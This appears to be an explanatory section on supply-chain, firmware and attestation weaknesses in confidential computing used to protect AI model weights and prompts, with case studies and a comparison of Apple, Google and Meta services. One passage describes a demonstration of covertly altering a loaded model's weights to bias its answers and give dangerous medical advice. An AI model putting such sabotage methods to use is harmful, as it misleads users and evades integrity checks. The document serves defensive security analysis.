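| Stage | What a compromise could give an attacker | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Hidden access to memory or keys in every chip of that design | No, the chip still signs valid reports |
| Manufacture | The same, possibly in selected chips | No |
| Key injection | Copies of the chips' secrets, which allow forged reports | No, the signatures are valid |
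| Board assembly | A device on the memory bus, such as an interposer | No, unless a start-up check catches it |
| Shipping | Altered or replaced parts | Only a replaced processor or GPU, if the verifier keeps a list of chips |
| Management controller | Control of the server's power, start-up firmware and host software | No, the processor's report does not cover the controller |
| Firmware signing | Malicious code on the secure processor, beneath every VM | Not on AMD, if the firmware has an accepted version number |
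| Guest image | The weights and all prompts | Only if the change came after the company recorded the reference value |
| Inference code | The weights and all prompts | Only if the measurement covers the code and the change came after the company recorded the reference value |

An intruder in Singapore who replaces the company's guest image gets no key, because the measurement changes. But if the intruder breaks into the company's build server and alters the image before release, the company will hash the altered image and send that hash to all three regions as the reference value, so every later check will pass.

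A program's hash identifies the program but guarantees nothing about what it does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the cloud provider to guarantee that nobody has leaked the private key behind a server's attestation. A provider that buys its processors from AMD or Intel cannot know this, so it can only pass on the chip maker's assurance.

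Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, lists counterfeit chips as a risk to AI hardware. A counterfeit GPU should fail attestation, because it has no key that NVIDIA certified. Attestation would not detect a counterfeit memory module or network card, because its reports do not cover those parts.

### Known intrusions

In 2020, the American software company SolarWinds sent its customers an update that contained a back door. Intruders, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had put a program on the company's build server that swapped a source file while the software was compiling. SolarWinds' developers saw nothing wrong in their code, and the company signed the compiled update, which about 18,000 customers received. If a customer had run the update inside a TEE, the attestation report would have matched SolarWinds' official release.

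In 2024, a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, hid a back door in two releases after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and found the cause before most systems had installed those releases. The company's guest image also runs Linux, so an ordinary update could have installed the back door there.

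Thieves have also taken firmware signing keys. After extortionists broke into the computer maker MSI in 2023, the firmware security company Binarly found that the leaked files contained firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard makes a processor check the first firmware it runs against a key that the manufacturer has permanently fused into the machine, so MSI could not replace the key in computers it had already sold. The leak affected personal computers and did not expose the keys behind TDX.

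The best evidence of tampering during shipping is a 2010 US National Security Agency document that Edward Snowden leaked. It describes intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, fitting them with implants and sending them on.

Attackers have also exploited management controllers. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks through a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that many server makers use. Eclypsium, another firmware security company, had discovered the flaw, which lets an attacker log in without a password.

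These intrusions show that attackers compromise build servers, signing keys and deliveries, all of which come before attestation. No public evidence connects any of the intrusions to a theft from a TEE.

### Weaknesses that researchers found

In 2024, Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key as the top-level key for Secure Boot. The firmware supplier AMI had labelled the key "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace it, but many did not, including Dell, Intel and Supermicro on some products. Someone had published the private half of the key online, so anyone who found it could approve their own start-up software on those machines.

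This leak gives an attacker control of the host, which matters less for a confidential VM because AMD and Intel already assume that the host is hostile.

The *management controller* is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard. Operators use it to remotely restart the machine, reinstall its software or update its firmware, even when the main processor is off. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who compromises the controller gains a lasting foothold in every system it controls, and that this is often difficult or impossible to detect.

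Eclypsium demonstrated the persistence in 2019 with an attack it named Cloudborne. The researchers rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, changed one bit in the controller's firmware and returned the server. When they rented it again, the change was still there. Eclypsium points out that malicious code could pass from one customer to the next in the same way.

Manufacturers have struggled to fix such flaws. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws that let a malicious update pass a Supermicro controller's signature check. One existed because Supermicro had not completely fixed an earlier flaw that NVIDIA found. An attacker with administrator access to the controller could install the malicious update directly. Without that access, an attacker could break into the servers that distribute updates and have customers install it.

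Binarly later found two more ways to bypass validation in shipped firmware, and warned in a statement carried by SpaceDaily that an implant can survive the usual process of preparing a server for its next user. Publishing the source code evidently did not prevent critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed flaws that let attackers bypass its login or gain extra privileges.

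A confidential VM should withstand a malicious controller, since the controller is outside its trusted computing base. But on many servers the controller can rewrite the flash chip that stores the BIOS, so a remote attacker who compromised the controller would have the access that Mior and the attack on Milan's root seed require.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

The October 2026 demonstration by Eclypsium and NVIDIA concerned sabotaging a model rather than stealing it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a joint effort to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

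The company can check a hash of the weights when a server loads them. After that, privileged software may be able to change the weights in memory. In a report quoted by International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the model answering questions. System prompts have the same problem.

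The researchers changed a model's weights remotely to raise its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In a second test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack takes less than a minute and users do not notice it. For the German hospital, the harmful advice in the second test is as serious as a leak of patient notes.

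An attacker could also aim for an effect that is harder to notice. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a small change could bias a coding model towards weak certificate checks or unsafe software components. Engineers might then install the resulting flaws in other systems.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. That is a good answer to an attack from the host, which Geller identifies as the easiest target, because confidential computing on the processor and GPU is designed to block such writes. The demonstration therefore supports turning on confidential computing.

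The reply does not cover an attacker who is already inside the VM. The GPU driver runs there and has access to the weights. If the driver's supplier had released a sabotaged version, the VM's measurement would match the reference value and the driver could still change the model. The company could periodically rehash the weights, but a malicious driver might supply the original values for the check.

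### Claims of back doors in chips

There is much less evidence that chip makers have built back doors into their chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that the features existed, and the regulator published no technical evidence. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, as "skeptical" of the claim. The commenter adds that a location tracker or radio-controlled switch would work poorly inside metal racks in a shielded building.

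In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has since produced such a board in public.

A company deciding where to focus its defenses has far better evidence for attacks on build servers and controllers than for hidden circuits in processors. The cases above do not rule out a hidden circuit, though, and a customer cannot check all of a processor's billions of transistors.

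### Can identical firmware be aimed at one customer?

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to worry less about the closed firmware under a TEE. Their system lets an outside group test a company's AI model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Their pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions, using an H100 on Google Cloud.

They accept that users have to trust AMD or Intel for the secure processor's firmware and the microcode, but argue that this layer "is identical for every user of the hardware", so an operator cannot use it to target a particular victim.

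The argument holds against a cloud operator acting alone, because the operator cannot sign AMD firmware and a verifier can reject old versions. It does not hold if someone steals a signing key or a government compels AMD to cooperate. AMD's reports give the firmware's version number but no hash of its contents. If AMD signed a malicious build with the same version number as a legitimate one, the operator could load it on a single server in Frankfurt, and that server's reports would look normal.

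Intel and NVIDIA offer somewhat better evidence. An Intel quote contains a hash of the TDX module, and an NVIDIA report contains measurements of the GPU's firmware. Customers who compared their reports could notice if one of them had received a special build. But Intel's microcode appears only as part of a version number.

Firmware that is identical everywhere can still target one customer. The secure processor measures every VM it launches, so malicious firmware could check for the company's measurement, which is not secret, and copy the memory-encryption key only for VMs that match. It would do nothing on other customers' machines, including those of most researchers looking for it.

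Both back doors described above were selective in this way. About 18,000 organisations received the SolarWinds update, but the intruders then exploited only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The XZ back door responded only to someone with a particular private key.

Distributing the same code to everyone makes an attack riskier to attempt. Any researcher with a copy might find the back door, and its discovery would damage the vendor everywhere. This deterrent is strongest for readable code and weakest for the encrypted or undocumented firmware that Trask and colleagues discuss.

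Google's closed-source guest firmware is also a weaker point in the pilot. Trask and colleagues say that each layer above the chip vendor's firmware should come from public source code. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the outside testers were partly hiding their questions from the company that ran the servers.

### Rebuilding the software

The official SolarWinds release did not match its source code, so reproducible builds would have exposed the attack to anyone who had the source. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different hash is enough to raise the alarm.

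Rebuilding the program from source would not easily have exposed the XZ back door. A contributor had put the script that activated it in the official source archive but not in the public code repository, so anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have reproduced the back door exactly.

A malicious compiler could have a similar effect by inserting a back door while translating clean source code. Everyone who used the same compiler would get the same malicious program with the same hash. To guard against this, developers can build the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results.

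The company in the example may also want to keep its inference code secret, in which case the hospital cannot rebuild it at all. Imamura proposes two programs, each running in a TEE, to handle this:

1. An *attestable builder* receives the secret source code, compiles it and issues a signed report containing a hash of the source and the measurement of the result.
2. An *attestable auditor* receives the same source code, runs agreed tests on it and issues a report containing the source's hash and the test results.
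3. The hospital checks that both reports contain the same source hash, and that the measurement matches the server it is using.

The hospital learns, without seeing the source code, that the running program was built from code that passed the tests. The programs that build and audit the code must be open to inspection, or the hospital would be trusting whoever wrote them.

Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for common security mistakes, inside an SGX enclave. Passing such a test is weak evidence against a deliberate back door. The company could also run many tests and show the hospital only the favourable results, so the hospital should specify the tests in advance. A malicious compiler inside the builder would defeat the scheme.

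### Open roots of trust and firmware audits

*Caliptra* is an open design for the part of a chip that establishes the chip's identity and measures its first firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project, and manufacturers can build the design into processors, GPUs and other data centre chips. Outsiders can read the circuit description and the code, which is a large improvement on AMD's undocumented fuses.

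A factory that injects a secret into a chip might keep a copy. Caliptra also addresses this risk by letting the chip's owner add random data after delivery. The chip derives its later identity keys from both the secret and the random data, so a thief with only the factory's secret could not compute them. In a rented server, the chip's owner is the cloud provider, so the company would rely on the provider to add the data properly.

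Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. A customer needs expensive equipment to compare a finished chip with the published circuit, and the comparison usually destroys the chip. Caliptra also occupies only a small part of a processor. It can measure AMD's or Intel's other firmware, but if that firmware is closed, a customer can't tell from a correct measurement how it behaves.

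Independent audits help with closed code. Under a programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, approved laboratories read a vendor's private source code and publish a short signed report with a hash of the firmware they reviewed. Customers can use the hash to check whether they are running the audited release.

Audits can miss flaws for a long time. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a critical flaw that can let attackers bypass Secure Boot in UEFI, the standard start-up firmware of modern computers. AI models at Google and Anthropic found it independently, 18 years after it appeared, and manufacturers were still releasing fixes in December 2026. AI should make audits cheaper and more thorough, but attackers can search the same firmware with similar tools.

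### How a public log works

A signature shows that a vendor approved a build, but not whether everyone else received the same one. With a public log, the vendor enters the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read, and users' software refuses to connect to a server whose measurement is missing from the list. To attack one customer with a special build, the vendor would have to publish that build's hash in the log.

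The log must prevent its operator from removing an entry unnoticed. Most designs use a Merkle tree, like the one that protected memory in the original SGX. The log's entries are the leaves, and each node above them is a hash of the two nodes below it. The operator signs the top hash, which changes if any entry changes.

A user can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. If the log has 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the operator can prove that one of them is present by supplying 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, one for each level of the tree, for a total of 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

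An operator could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing one only to the victim. Independent *witnesses* make this harder by signing the top hash they have seen. Users accept a log only if enough witnesses have signed its top hash.

The company could run such a log for its own inference software. The hospital's client would accept only measurements listed in the log, so the company could not secretly switch the hospital to a version that stores patient notes. The company could also check the log for entries it had not made, which would show that someone had taken over its release process.

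However, a log records a malicious release the same way as a legitimate one. SolarWinds would have logged its altered update as a normal release. The entry would have helped investigators find every affected customer later, but it would not have stopped the attack.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that processes personal AI requests in their data centres, and each promises that its staff cannot read the requests. All three services use attestation, but outsiders can check some of them much more thoroughly than others.

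| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Apple, on servers with its own chips | Google for its TPUs, AMD for processors | AMD and NVIDIA |
| What outsiders can inspect | Released software images, some source code and a test environment | A summary of an outside audit; no source code at the end of 2025 | Software hashes in a log run by a third party, and audit reports |
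| Hardware checks before use | X-ray and optical scans of circuit boards | No comparable public account | No comparable public account |
| Main outside findings | Researchers test the software themselves, for bounties | Strong limits on access, unless Google as a whole chose to remove them | Missing freshness check, risk of identifying users, builds that outsiders could not reproduce |

**Apple** uses its log most strictly. An iPhone encrypts requests only for servers whose measured software appears in the log, and Apple publishes the software images so that researchers can run them on a Mac. At the end of 2025, the builds were not fully reproducible, so researchers could not confirm that the released software came from the published source code.

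Apple designs the chips in its own servers, writes the software and operates the machines. Users therefore need to trust only Apple, but no other company's hardware provides a check on it. This will change somewhat as Apple extends the service to NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud, where users will also rely on NVIDIA and Google.

Apple checks its hardware more thoroughly than a cloud customer can arrange. Apple keeps scans of each board, compares them with reference images, and later re-examines a sample of the servers in use. Sampling works better against widespread tampering than against a single implant. If 10 servers out of 1,000 contained an implant, examining 50 at random would find at least one of them about 40% of the time. One compromised server is enough to steal a model's weights, and if only one contained an implant, the same sample would find it 5% of the time.

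All three services therefore also try to stop an attacker from directing a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Apple sends requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's internet address. An attacker who controls one server then sees only the requests that happen to arrive there. This would do little for the hospital, because its requests contain its own patients' notes.

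Google gives outsiders the least to examine. Without the source code, even a complete public list of hashes would show only that all users were getting the same program. NCC Group's review concluded that Google had limited the risk of data exposure well, except for the risk that Google as an organisation would decide to expose the data. The company in the example faces the same risk from any large cloud provider.

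Meta operates the servers but buys its chips from other companies, so a different party signs the attestation reports. Meta also has physical access to the servers, so the cheap interposer attacks apply.

Trail of Bits showed that such an attack could have worked because Meta's attestation reports did not include a fresh random number from the user. An attacker who physically extracted a server's private key could have used it with an old report to intercept conversations indefinitely. Meta fixed this, but researchers later found that an attacker could still relay its attestation.

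The auditors also rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. They warned that changing a single instruction in one program could create a back door, and that independent reviewers could not detect it without seeing how the release was built from the source code. Meta had made partial progress on this problem by the end of 2025.
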